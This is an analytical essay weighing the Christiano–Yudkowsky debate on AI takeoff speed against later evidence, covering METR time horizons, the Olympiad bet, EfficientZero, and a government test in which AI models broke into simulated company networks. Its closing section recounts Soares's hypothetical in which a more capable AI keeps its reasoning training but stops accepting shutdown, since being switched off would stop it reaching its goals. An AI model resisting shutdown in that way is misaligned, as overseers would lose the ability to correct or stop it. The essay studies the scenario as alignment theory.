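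One commenter compared Yudkowsky's AGI to a steam locomotive that is missing a valve. People can push it at walking pace, and once someone fits the valve, it accelerates to full speed. Another objected that the first steam engines were inefficient pumps, which needed decades of improvement before any could move its own weight. A third defended Yudkowsky's view, replying that first versions need not all be equally weak, and gave the example of the first nuclear bombs, which were crude compared with later ones but still destroyed cities.

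Evidence about animals could change both men's views. Yudkowsky argued that if larger brains were enough, elephants or big dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, because an enlarged brain would have used a smaller share of their energy. He concluded that the ancestors of humans must have had better mental machinery. Christiano answered that chimpanzees are already exceptionally clever and that brains had been growing quickly in both primates and birds, which suggests that the important changes came well before humans. Yudkowsky partly agreed, since he expected about 95% of the machinery to be present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. But when Cotra asked what would follow if the step from chimpanzee to human was mostly a matter of brain size, he said it would affect his views on takeoff.

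He said the equivalent for AI would be systems like GPT-3 no longer improving with scale and needing a new architecture to get much further. He would take that as a sign that humans differ from chimpanzees in kind. Christiano didn't think GPT-3 lacked any core. He expected its successors to "gracefully glide up" to an intelligence that could improve itself, and thought that even GPT-5 would manage a takeoff, though very slowly, if somebody asked it to.

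### The pile and the slower self-improver

The core of generality explains why AI might become general suddenly. To explain why it would then improve so fast, Yudkowsky borrowed a model from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, each neutron that splits an atom releases others, some of which split further atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of successors per neutron. If a pile starts with 100,000 neutrons and a factor of 0.999, four or five neutrons are left after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, just a fifth of one percent higher, there are about 2.2 billion.

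In this analogy, improvements that an AI makes to itself take the place of neutrons. If each improvement leads on average to slightly less than one more, progress dies out unless people keep adding to it, but if each leads to slightly more than one, progress keeps growing without their help. Christiano had written that an AI mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky accepted that but thought the mediocre one might come only a month earlier, or even an hour. He pointed out that someone in Chicago in 1942 could also have found an almost critical pile an hour before the critical one.

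Christiano answered that a slower self-improving system would already have taken off. If one system can take off in a day, an earlier one could do it in a month and would have taken off first. He guessed that the time AI needs to take off by itself is halving every year. Suppose, with made-up starting figures, that people double AI's ability once a year and that AI working alone would initially need eight years to do the same.

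| Year | Time people need to double AI's ability | Time AI alone would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 4 years |
| 3 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 4 | 1 year | 1 year |

In the fourth year AI contributes as much as people do, and together they double its ability in six months. AI alone would take about a year, and that time would have to halve almost six more times to reach a week. An AI that fast cannot be the first to overtake human researchers, because a much slower one has already matched them. This is why Christiano expected AI to take over its own improvement when doublings took about a year rather than weeks.

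The acceleration afterwards is still very quick. In Christiano's sequence, AI capability doubles in one year, then in six months, then in three. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the last, the five after the one-year doubling take less than a year in total and make AI 32 times as capable. So the practical difference between the two pictures may be a year or two in which people can see research speeding up.

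Yudkowsky did not accept that every AI has some takeoff time. He thought GPT-3 would get nowhere even with a billion times as long to think. Cotra suggested that both men expected the time to fall from infinity to a finite number, and that they really disagreed about whether that number would be large at first, as Christiano thought, or small, as Yudkowsky thought. The comparison with a nuclear pile doesn't settle this. Growth can be slow just above the threshold for a chain reaction. If the number of neutrons grows by a factor of 1.001 each generation, it takes about 700 generations to double, and with a factor of 1.0001 it takes about 7,000. Whether anyone has time to notice depends on how long a generation lasts and how fast the factor rises. A neutron generation lasts a fraction of a second, but a round of AI research includes experiments and training runs that can take days or months.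 This supports Christiano's view for as long as progress depends on large experiments.

### Time horizons and reasoning models

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. That figure was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues reported that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

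METR's older estimate was slower, at a doubling every seven months, or roughly threefold growth a year. The post *METR Time Horizons* calculated in early 2026 that the rate had risen to about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not come by November.

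This acceleration is a much smaller break from the trend than AlphaGo's. At the old rate, a one-hour horizon would have grown to about seven hours in those 20 months. Reaching the actual 27 hours would have taken 33 months, so AI is about 13 months ahead of the old trend, compared with Christiano's figure of ten years for Go. The gain was also spread over many models from several companies.

The trend seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A possible remaining bias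 is that METR used more skilled people to time its harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less, so METR has had to keep adding longer ones.

AI looks less capable in OpenAI's and Google's own work than projections of METR's measure suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared those projections with data from the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than projected. Christiano had said that a big mismatch between what AI seems technically able to do and what it actually does would look to him like Yudkowsky's world, especially if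 AI looked very clever and added little value. The mismatch exists, but programmers and their employers pay billions for these systems, so the part about little value has not come true.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested for a break in the trend by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Each was fitted to earlier results and judged by how well it predicted later ones. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch's general index, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics. The best fit for these was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved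 two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

The fourth measure, an index based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. Its tasks allow a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suspects that recent training has not targeted these conditions. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Epoch also found that several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well as the pair of lines, so the exact size of the break is uncertain.

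Reasoning models are the best technical evidence for Yudkowsky so far. Cotra had suggested that strong upward breaks on benchmarks should count in his favour even if he hadn't predicted the particular break. Christiano agreed that any big break in the relationship between a model's size and its performance would be significant evidence. Epoch measured progress against time rather than model size, and some of the gain came from letting models do more computing per answer, so the result doesn't exactly match Christiano's condition. Christiano had also allowed for some surprises, expecting perhaps one innovation in any important field to be worth as much as making the model ten times larger, with such innovations accounting for a minority of progress. If a break like the one from reasoning models was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, which seems generous enough, it provides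 one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

It is harder to say who was right about architecture, because neither man's prediction was precise enough to be proved wrong. Christiano thought that stacking more layers would be enough, perhaps with a change to what training optimises. Yudkowsky expected at least one major architectural change to be needed, and offered to rate examples in advance as large or small. One of Christiano's examples was a network that takes random internal actions and learns from the results by reinforcement. Yudkowsky wasn't sure he had understood it but said it sounded large. Developers train reasoning models in a rather similar way, by sampling many chains of steps and reinforcing those that lead to correct answers. But the underlying network is still generally a transformer, the design GPT-3 used, and Christiano had allowed for a change in what training optimises.

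Even smooth graphs would not have refuted Yudkowsky's view. He told Christiano that the technology that ends the world might at first show no great jump on existing tasks, and then improve much faster on tasks that few people were measuring.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in programming. In 2021 language models failed most high-school competition problems. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the subject of the two men's bet. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to understanding which optimisation problems computers can solve even approximately. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved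 the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology.

AI took about four years to get from failing at competition problems to Olympiad gold, and then about 15 months to get from gold to solving problems that the best living mathematicians had failed to solve. A talented student might need a decade or more to cover part of that second stretch. Measured by Christiano's condition, the whole progression still took years. The second stretch was short, as Yudkowsky predicted when he said that AI would move quickly from replacing ordinary professionals to replacing the best. But Christiano also expected progress to accelerate, and 15 months is close to the couple of years that Cotra attributed to both men. The progress is better described as very fast growth than as the kind of jump that would count against Christiano.

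Nobody has a scale that could settle this more exactly. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, because a small increase in score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Open problems are even harder to use as a scale, since nobody can say how many Olympiad problems would equal the Riemann hypothesis in difficulty. However, the companies involved are among the best-funded in the world, so the results fit Christiano's claim about crowded fields.

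### A jump in hacking

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published the most abrupt result of the year on 1 December 2026. It had tested whether AI models could break into its hardest simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded without human help in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April. The December test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was actively defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

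Steady improvement can produce what looks like a discontinuity, a change from no successes to no failures. Breaking into a network takes a long chain of steps, and one failure can end the attempt. Suppose there are 30 steps and the attacker can't retry. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the chain in about 4% of attempts. That rises to 74% if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and to 97% if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. The institute's result therefore doesn't show that the underlying skill jumped.

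The result does support Yudkowsky's point that a small gain in skill can have an enormous effect, since an attacker either breaks into a network or doesn't. A company watching for break-ins would have had little warning between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, no matter how smoothly reliability improved. The result doesn't affect Christiano's conditions, which concern the skill itself and its economic value.

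### How much AI speeds up AI research

When Yudkowsky asked what would fulfil Christiano's prediction, Christiano said that at some point people and AI together would be twice as good at making further progress as before, measured by actual results with all the usual bottlenecks. It might then take another six months for AI to double the speed again, and three months for the next doubling. The doubling had to apply to the field as a whole, so a system that only helped to write papers or lay out chips would not count. Christiano said he would have been wrong if bottlenecks prevented such a doubling from ever happening.

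METR has now estimated a similar acceleration at one company, Anthropic. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that scores on an index of Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence, and its broader estimate is very uncertain. Extra spending or a good research idea could explain part of the acceleration.

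If AI does account for most of the 1.9-fold increase, Anthropic has roughly reached the fourth year in the table, where AI contributes as much as people. It would have done so with AI that is still mediocre in important ways. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Christiano said a mediocre self-improver like this would come first, and it has been in use for months without a takeoff. Yudkowsky never ruled out such a system, but he did say he would not be surprised by a powerful prototype whose predecessors had been no use for automating AI research. At Anthropic, the predecessors have plainly been useful. This supports Christiano's view, but only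 weakly, because it rests on one uncertain estimate from one company.

Yudkowsky would probably dispute METR's measurement. In 2021 he questioned what the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress could be, and said he had only a rough feeling that the field had moved faster in 2015–2017 than in the three years after. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a given task requires, or how the results of a fixed budget improve. METR's figure depends on a benchmark index, so it has the same problems of scale that benchmarks have.

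If AI did all AI research before the end of the world, that would count more clearly against Yudkowsky. When Christiano spoke of this, Yudkowsky replied that it sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, and so doesn't happen, though he didn't want to be too definite until he understood what it meant. This hasn't happened, since people still choose research directions and judge results, perhaps because models lack the necessary judgement, as their poor results on METR's judgement tasks suggest.

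One of Christiano's own predictions is closer to failing. He didn't expect automated researchers that could do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input until world output had doubled within a four-year period. Today's models can write, run and debug many such experiments on their own. They still fall short if an automated researcher must also decide which experiments are worth doing. If that isn't required, they have arrived before world growth has sped up. Christiano did allow for their arrival at the very beginning of the four-year doubling, but if that doubling is starting now, world output will have to reach twice its present size by the end of 2030.

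## What happened in the two cases that both sides scored?

Most of the conditions that Christiano and Yudkowsky named in 2021 are still open or in dispute, but in two cases one man conceded that the other had come out ahead. The first concerned a program that learned to play Atari games, and Yudkowsky conceded it within the month. The second, a forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad, took nearly four years to settle, and Christiano conceded it.

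### The Atari result

Christiano and Yudkowsky began arguing about EfficientZero on 3 November 2021, when Yudkowsky posted the paper that introduced it. The program had reportedly learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play, while MuZero, the DeepMind program it improved on, had trained on 200 million. Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to current AI. He gave it this much weight because he thought it came from the most AGI-like part of the field and believed DeepMind had worked hard on the problem.

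The two figures differ by a factor of 2,000, but they aren't directly comparable because MuZero had apparently ended up playing better. Shah pointed to the paper's comparison, in which both programs had only 100,000 frames and EfficientZero's average score was 2.7 times the previous best. Yudkowsky replied that a ratio of scores meant little, and he wanted to know how many frames the earlier method would need to catch up. Christiano agreed that frames were the natural unit. Shah thought the measure was reasonable but noisy, because Atari programs often stop improving no matter how long they train.

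That evening Yudkowsky passed on the writer Gwern's estimate that a version of MuZero that replays old frames would need about four times as many frames to match EfficientZero. Gwern had got this figure by extending a line on a graph. When Yudkowsky asked the paper's first author about it, the author said the team hadn't measured it.

Christiano had meanwhile asked how fast the benchmark had been improving and how much work had gone into it. The next day he guessed that the best methods had become four times as efficient in one year and twice as efficient in the next, so another fourfold gain was not very surprising. He thought the true gain was probably somewhat more than fourfold, which made it "at least possibly surprising". He went through the paper's table of 27 games and judged that progress on eight of them had been both large and faster than the trend.

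He also found that the best method in late 2020 was SPR, from a much smaller academic group, not MuZero. MuZero learns a model of the game and uses it to search ahead through possible moves, but it learns the model from only a few numbers per frame, such as the reward. SPR doesn't search, but it predicts its own internal description of the next state, which gives it far more to learn from. EfficientZero in effect combines the two. It searches like MuZero and, like SPR, compares each state it predicts with the one it computes from the frame that actually follows. Beth Barnes, another participant, thought this combination so obvious that she was confused about why DeepMind hadn't tried it. Christiano argued that if simply joining two existing methods would have beaten the record comfortably, the record can't have been hard to beat.

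Yudkowsky had said that anyone with Christiano's worldview must either deny such a jump or make an excuse for it. Christiano rejected that choice, because he thought the likelihood of a fourfold gain in a year depended on how fast progress had been, how many people were working on the problem, and how directly they were aiming at this measure. If DeepMind had made a comparable effort in 2020 and made no progress, he would have given a new project perhaps a 10–20% chance of big progress, and its success would have counted against him. But events with a 10% chance do happen, and Yudkowsky could gain from one only if he had given it more than 10%. He would then have had to give less probability to the ordinary outcomes that happen the rest of the time.

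Yudkowsky answered part of this well. In October he had posted a graph of steady benchmark progress as slight evidence for Christiano's view. Most of those benchmarks weren't profitable either, he argued, so if Christiano's view predicted little about EfficientZero, it should get little credit for the steady progress on the graph. Christiano replied that most things people work on a lot do improve gradually, and that he would rather make predictions in advance. Yudkowsky's objection still limits how much support Christiano can claim from unprofitable benchmarks.

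Ngo also argued that DeepMind seemed to believe learning from little data mattered for AGI, and that if it had neglected the problem anyway, this counted against Christiano's theory that people working directly towards AGI keep progress smooth. Christiano thought learning Atari games extremely fast was a poor test even of that skill, and guessed there was a 50% chance that DeepMind agreed. Shah, who worked at DeepMind, was fairly confident that some of his colleagues didn't agree.

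### Karnofsky's question and the "Bayes point"

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, joined the discussion on 5 November because he was confused. He had taken Yudkowsky to mean that EfficientZero was at least ten times as efficient as earlier methods, and probably much more. After Gwern's estimate, he expected Yudkowsky to withdraw the claim or at least pause. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought that a fourfold gain refuted Christiano, or that gains of that size would drive an abrupt takeoff.

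Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his own fault. He had at first expected a gain of between 10 and 100 times, and should have made clear that a fourfold gain was much less of a refutation. He thought a tenfold improvement could start the kind of takeoff he had in mind, but that its size mattered less than what it made possible. He expected the real trouble to come when some necessary step went from impossible to merely expensive. In a story he was drafting, Google Brain publishes what looks like a 20% improvement, and another project uses it to build a system that keeps learning as it runs. Karnofsky answered that on this account the Atari result should hardly change anyone's mind. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that a fourfold gain over two years was the normal speed of software improvement and didn't challenge Christiano's view at all.

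If what a gain makes possible matters more than its size, even a much larger Atari gain would have been weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's view than he first suggested.

On 26 November Christiano claimed credit. He named three facts that had come out his way:

- The gain seemed much smaller than Yudkowsky had first believed, and closer to earlier progress.
- DeepMind had published similar results just after the argument, so an outside group hadn't pulled ahead of it after all.
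- DeepMind hadn't cared much about this measure. A friend of Barnes's there said the company had tried the method before it was concentrating on data efficiency, found no benefit, and dropped it for a while.

Christiano said he would have updated towards Yudkowsky if only one of these had turned out to be true, so the fact that all three did must count somewhat in Christiano's favour. As with AI's rapid growth, the outcome he expected supports his view only slightly. To use made-up numbers, if he had given an 85% chance to at least two of the three being true and Yudkowsky had given 60%, the result would favour Christiano by 85 to 60, or about half a bit of evidence.

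"I broadly agree; you win a Bayes point," Yudkowsky replied, meaning credit for an outcome that was more probable on Christiano's view than on his own. He blamed his mistake partly on rushing in without allowing for the winner's curse, which means that the most exciting-sounding results are also the most likely to be exaggerated, especially since authors describe their own work in exciting terms. But he accepted that carelessness wasn't the whole problem, because under his model such a jump could happen, under Christiano's it shouldn't, and it mostly hadn't. He also granted that people could fairly wonder how often he made similar mistakes when Christiano wasn't there to catch them.

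Both men said the point is a small one. The size of the gain still depended on Gwern's extrapolation, and neither man had written down probabilities beforehand. Christiano's second fact is the most solid. DeepMind's paper used harder environments than Atari, and it also tested MuZero with SPR's kind of prediction added. The addition roughly doubled MuZero's efficiency, which is about what Christiano would have guessed.

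### Quiet weeks and jumps

Yudkowsky also gave a reason not to make too much of his concession. He said that even if progress is sharp and jerky, it has to look slow almost all the time, so people should judge his view over many events. If he was right, Christiano would win a little in most weeks, and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two.

The arithmetic supports him. To illustrate the scoring with invented rates, suppose his view gives a 2% chance of a jump in any week and Christiano's gives 0.5%.

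A quiet week: 99.5% ÷ 98% ≈ 1.015, or 0.022 bits for Christiano

A jump: 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4, or 2 bits for Yudkowsky

One jump therefore offsets about 91 weeks without one. Yudkowsky scores better if jumps happen more often than about once every 21 months, and Christiano scores better if they are rarer. Over five years, Yudkowsky's rate implies about five jumps and Christiano's about one.

| Jumps in five years | Net evidence | Approximate odds |
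|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 bits for Christiano | 13 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.7 bits for Christiano | 3 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 bits for Yudkowsky | 1.3 to 1 |
| 4 | 2.4 bits for Yudkowsky | 5 to 1 |
| 5 | 4.4 bits for Yudkowsky | 21 to 1 |

So five quiet years are much stronger evidence than one quiet month, which is nearly worthless. The table also shows that the result depends heavily on what counts as a jump, because each extra one multiplies the odds in Yudkowsky's favour by about four. Someone who counts only the arrival of reasoning models as a jump in the five years since 2021 would favour Christiano by 13 to 1. Someone who also counts the 2025 Olympiad result and the sudden success at breaking into simulated networks would lean slightly towards Yudkowsky.

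EfficientZero shows why the list of events has to be fixed beforehand. Yudkowsky noticed it because it looked like a jump, and the jump looked smaller once people examined it. If people add only what catches their attention, the portfolio will have too many jumps and too few quiet weeks. It will have too few jumps if critics can dismiss each one afterwards as a benchmark that nobody cared about. Christiano agreed that the evidence should come from a portfolio and said EfficientZero was the kind of thing he would put in it, but the two men never listed the other events.

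### The terms of the Olympiad bet

The two sides did choose one event in advance. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day and seven points for each complete solution. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) says that each country sends a team of six and that about 8% of contestants win gold.

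Christiano, who had been at the Olympiad in 2008, first thought an AI gold by 2025 was out of reach and put the probability below 4%. Then he looked through recent exam papers and found that four complete solutions were sometimes enough for gold, and that a machine might solve several of the problems more or less mechanically. He doubled his estimate to 8% that week, though there had been no new AI progress. The bet covered the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 and required the AI to be built before the contest it entered.

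He added a second forecast as a purer test of ability, giving a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those Olympiads. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases he used problem 3, because he considered geometry and algebra easier for a machine.

Yudkowsky spent less time on his forecast. He gave at least a 16% chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, and gave no figure for the hardest problem. Christiano treated this as exactly 16%. He thought a silver or bronze medal much more likely, at perhaps 20%, and said he would give Yudkowsky no credit for one.

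Both men, then, expected AI to fail. The stakes follow from their numbers:

If an AI wins gold: 16% ÷ 8% = 2, or 1 bit for Yudkowsky

If none does: 92% ÷ 84% ≈ 1.10, or 0.13 bits for Christiano

Yudkowsky stood to win nearly eight times as much as he could lose, because he was backing the less likely outcome. Each man's own probabilities gave him a small expected gain, about 0.05 bits for Yudkowsky and 0.04 for Christiano. Neither had reason to think the bet would teach anyone much unless the unlikely outcome happened.

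Christiano was also uneasy about the terms because he believed that most people working in deep learning would have given gold an even higher chance than Yudkowsky did. A win for Yudkowsky would therefore do little to distinguish his theory of intelligence from the optimism common in the field. Christiano would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky took the more unusual position.

### What Christiano committed himself to

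In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022), Christiano wrote that if AI won gold, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Few people in this debate have said what result, by what date, would change their mind and by how much.

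The likelihood ratios behind these moves come from comparing the odds before and after.

| Belief | Before | After | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard takeoff | 30%, odds of 3 to 7 | 50%, odds of 1 to 1 | 7 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.3 |
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25%, odds of 1 to 3 | 40%, odds of 2 to 3 | 2 |

Together with his 8% forecast, the first ratio implies that he gave gold about a 13% chance if takeoff was going to be hard and just under 6% if it wasn't. It also implies that if AI had gone four years without winning gold, he should have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only from 30% to about 28%.

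Christiano thought an early gold in a school mathematics contest would bear on takeoff because it would suggest that AI is limited more by social facts and engineering effort, such as whether anyone has seriously tried, than by the slow and smooth scaling of machine learning. If so, a determined push could produce sudden progress elsewhere too. He thought gold would also support Yudkowsky's belief that the future is hard to predict, since Christiano felt he understood AI well enough for his surprise to be somewhat justified.

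Christiano also specified what the bet wouldn't show. It bore little on deep facts about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It couldn't test extrapolation from trends, because there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Theorem proving had attracted little investment and had little economic value, so a jump there wouldn't contradict his claim about crowded fields or his forecast of heavy investment in important ones. These issues made up most of what the two men had argued about that autumn, and Christiano said they had been unable to find a bet on any of them.

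He added a qualification that later mattered. If AI won gold in only some of the four years, without being able to solve the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction, but somewhat less.

### July 2025

In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion geometry program solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal, though some took them days. They solved problem 6 but not problem 3. Under Christiano's rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

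Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted rules for settling the bet in the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market. The AI had to exist before 15 July and keep to the contestants' time limits. Only complete solutions counted. The AI could write its proofs formally or in ordinary language and generate many candidates, but it had to choose one itself for marking. The company couldn't adjust the system after seeing the problems, or run it a hundred times and report the best attempt. When traders asked whether a new model could win by solving the 2024 problems, Christiano replied that he would judge only by the 2025 Olympiad.

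Yudkowsky's prediction was ambiguous because he had spoken of a capability existing by the end of 2025, which could include a system that attempted the problems months after the contest. Christiano said he would have given that version about 10%, and that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on those terms, they hadn't been predicting the same event. Yudkowsky wrote on Manifold that he expected them to work out how the debate had settled and hopefully write it up.

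The ambiguity didn't affect the result. OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold, and Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Both systems were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. Each solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's answers, and the Olympiad's own coordinators marked Google's. A commenter on the original post thought at first that OpenAI's result didn't quite meet the terms. The prediction market then resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

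Yudkowsky won on the medal forecast. Christiano's other forecast gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and no AI solved problem 6, which was the hardest under his rule. That result counted very little in his favor because he had given success such a low probability. If Yudkowsky had given it 8%, Christiano would have gained 0.06 bits from the failure.

The unsolved problem also triggered Christiano's qualification, as did the lack of a gold in the three earlier years. He never said how much smaller the update should be. If it were half as large, measured in bits, his probability of a hard takeoff would rise from 30% to about 40% instead of 50%.

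Christiano's review of his forecast, which he posted on Manifold before the result, is more informative than the score. He said he had made the common mistake of overestimating how hard tasks in his own field are, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the subject they disagreed on most. But he didn't think these biases explained most of the error. Public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had simply been much faster than he thought likely, close to the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

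AI also won gold in a different way than Christiano had feared. He had worried that a more traditional theorem prover would handle geometry, inequalities and certain equations, and win gold in a year when 28 points were enough. This describes 2024 well, except that the system missed gold. In 2025 the threshold was 35, and general language models reached it. He had thought it very unlikely that such a model could solve hard combinatorics problems that each need a new idea. Problem 6 was one of these, and he was still right about it in July 2025.

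### How many bits is one forecast worth?

The full bit assumes that each man's number reflected his view of AI. A commenter on the 2022 post thought this far too generous. Christiano had written that someone who trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much if Yudkowsky won. The commenter would have shifted trust towards Yudkowsky by a factor of only 1.05 (0.07 bits) if he won, and towards Christiano by 1.005 if Yudkowsky lost, because neither man seemed to have worked very hard on the question.

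Another commenter explained that the higher figure comes from strictly treating each man as a bettor who stakes his credibility. But the bet compared a few hours of Christiano's thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, and people want to know whose model of AI is right. Christiano basically agreed with the objection. He moved the advice about doubling into a footnote and wrote that it would be reasonable not to update very much.

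The size of the discount depends on how closely the forecasts followed from the worldviews. Suppose there is an even chance that the stated numbers reflect the worldviews, and that otherwise the numbers are noise and both worldviews imply a 12% chance of gold. Gold then has a probability of 14% on Yudkowsky's view and 10% on Christiano's, so the win is worth about half a bit. To get the commenter's ratio of 1.05, the chance that the numbers reflect the worldviews has to be about 7%. This seems too low, given that Christiano looked through several years' problems and then wrote down what a loss would mean for his beliefs. The case for a large discount is better on Yudkowsky's side, since he arrived at 16% quickly, without showing how it followed from his theory. Half a bit is a reasonable guess, and roughly what Christiano got for EfficientZero using the made-up numbers.

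The choice of problems is another reason to give the result less weight. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned that even a gold medal might tell us nothing if the problems happened to suit machines. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this is close to what happened. On the difficulty scale it uses, kept by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, the five problems the models solved were rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth was rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal". An Olympiad usually has two hard problems. Since 2000, only one other Olympiad has had as many as five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems have been as hard as the sixth.

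AI systems had already solved problems this hard. In 2024, AlphaProof had solved one rated 40, and in May 2025 Google reported that its Deep Think system had solved one rated 30 from the American national contest. Even the publicly released Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25 when given four tries. The new models could have shown a new ability only on problem 6, which was so much harder than the rest that failing it ruled out little except extremely rapid progress.

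The models' proofs were mostly unremarkable. On problem 3, the hardest they solved, they took the same direct route as people do. Problem 1 was the easiest for humans, who can see that removing a line along one side of a triangle leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle. The models needed paragraphs of algebra to reach that conclusion, probably because they couldn't picture it. Epoch AI did find a real advance in reliability, because each model submitted only one set of answers and left no logical gaps in five long proofs that no computer could check automatically.

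This argument counts against reading the medal as a sudden leap, but it doesn't cancel Yudkowsky's win. Christiano's 8% already allowed for lucky papers, since he expected that an AI would need one. A more typical paper also might not have kept the models from gold, because harder problems lower the students' scores and therefore the threshold. Epoch AI's point that AI had reached this standard some months earlier makes Christiano's forecast look worse, because in 2022 he had given that little chance too. The uncertainty about whether AI could solve anything harder than the five easier problems also didn't last long, since AI was proving famous open conjectures 15 months later.

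Luck with the problems matters more when the win is used as evidence about takeoff. An early gold is expected if progress comes in jumps, but also if progress is smooth and faster than people thought. The second explanation has a good deal of independent support, since many forecasters of the time made the same error as Christiano, whatever they believed about discontinuities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in its large forecasting tournament underestimated AI progress, including scores on a benchmark of competition mathematics, and that superforecasters underestimated it most. The route to gold also looked fairly smooth, with a silver medal in 2024, a problem of medium difficulty solved in May 2025, and five easy or medium ones in July. Christiano set his ratio of 2.3 for hard takeoff before he knew any of this, and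 the intermediate steps make the evidence for hard takeoff weaker than that ratio implies. The ratio of 2 for transformative AI by 2040 needs no such reduction, because it depends only on how soon the abilities arrived.

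## What did each side say would show whether alignment survives a rise in ability?

The Olympiad bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky gave evidence only about how fast AI's abilities were improving. They made no comparable bet about whether a system that behaves well now will still behave well when it is far more capable. Soares set out the discontinuity camp's answer to that question in two posts in 2022, and most of the conditions people have stated since are replies to him or refinements of his argument.

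### How the turn would happen

Soares pictures general competence as a well. Many kinds of training push a system towards it, and the system slides in once it gets close enough. But Soares says the system's goal is a "free parameter" of the well. Good reasoning serves almost any goal, so a system can become a much better reasoner without anything correcting a slightly wrong goal.

He illustrates this with an imaginary company called OpenMind, whose researchers train AI systems in games and simulations. The systems pursue goals that their operators describe in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and leave the landscape of Minecraft mostly intact. The researchers conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes more capable and begins to generalise far outside its training. This reinforces its training not to fool itself about bad situations, because accurate beliefs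 help with any goal, but its training to accept shutdown fails, because being switched off would stop it from achieving any goal.

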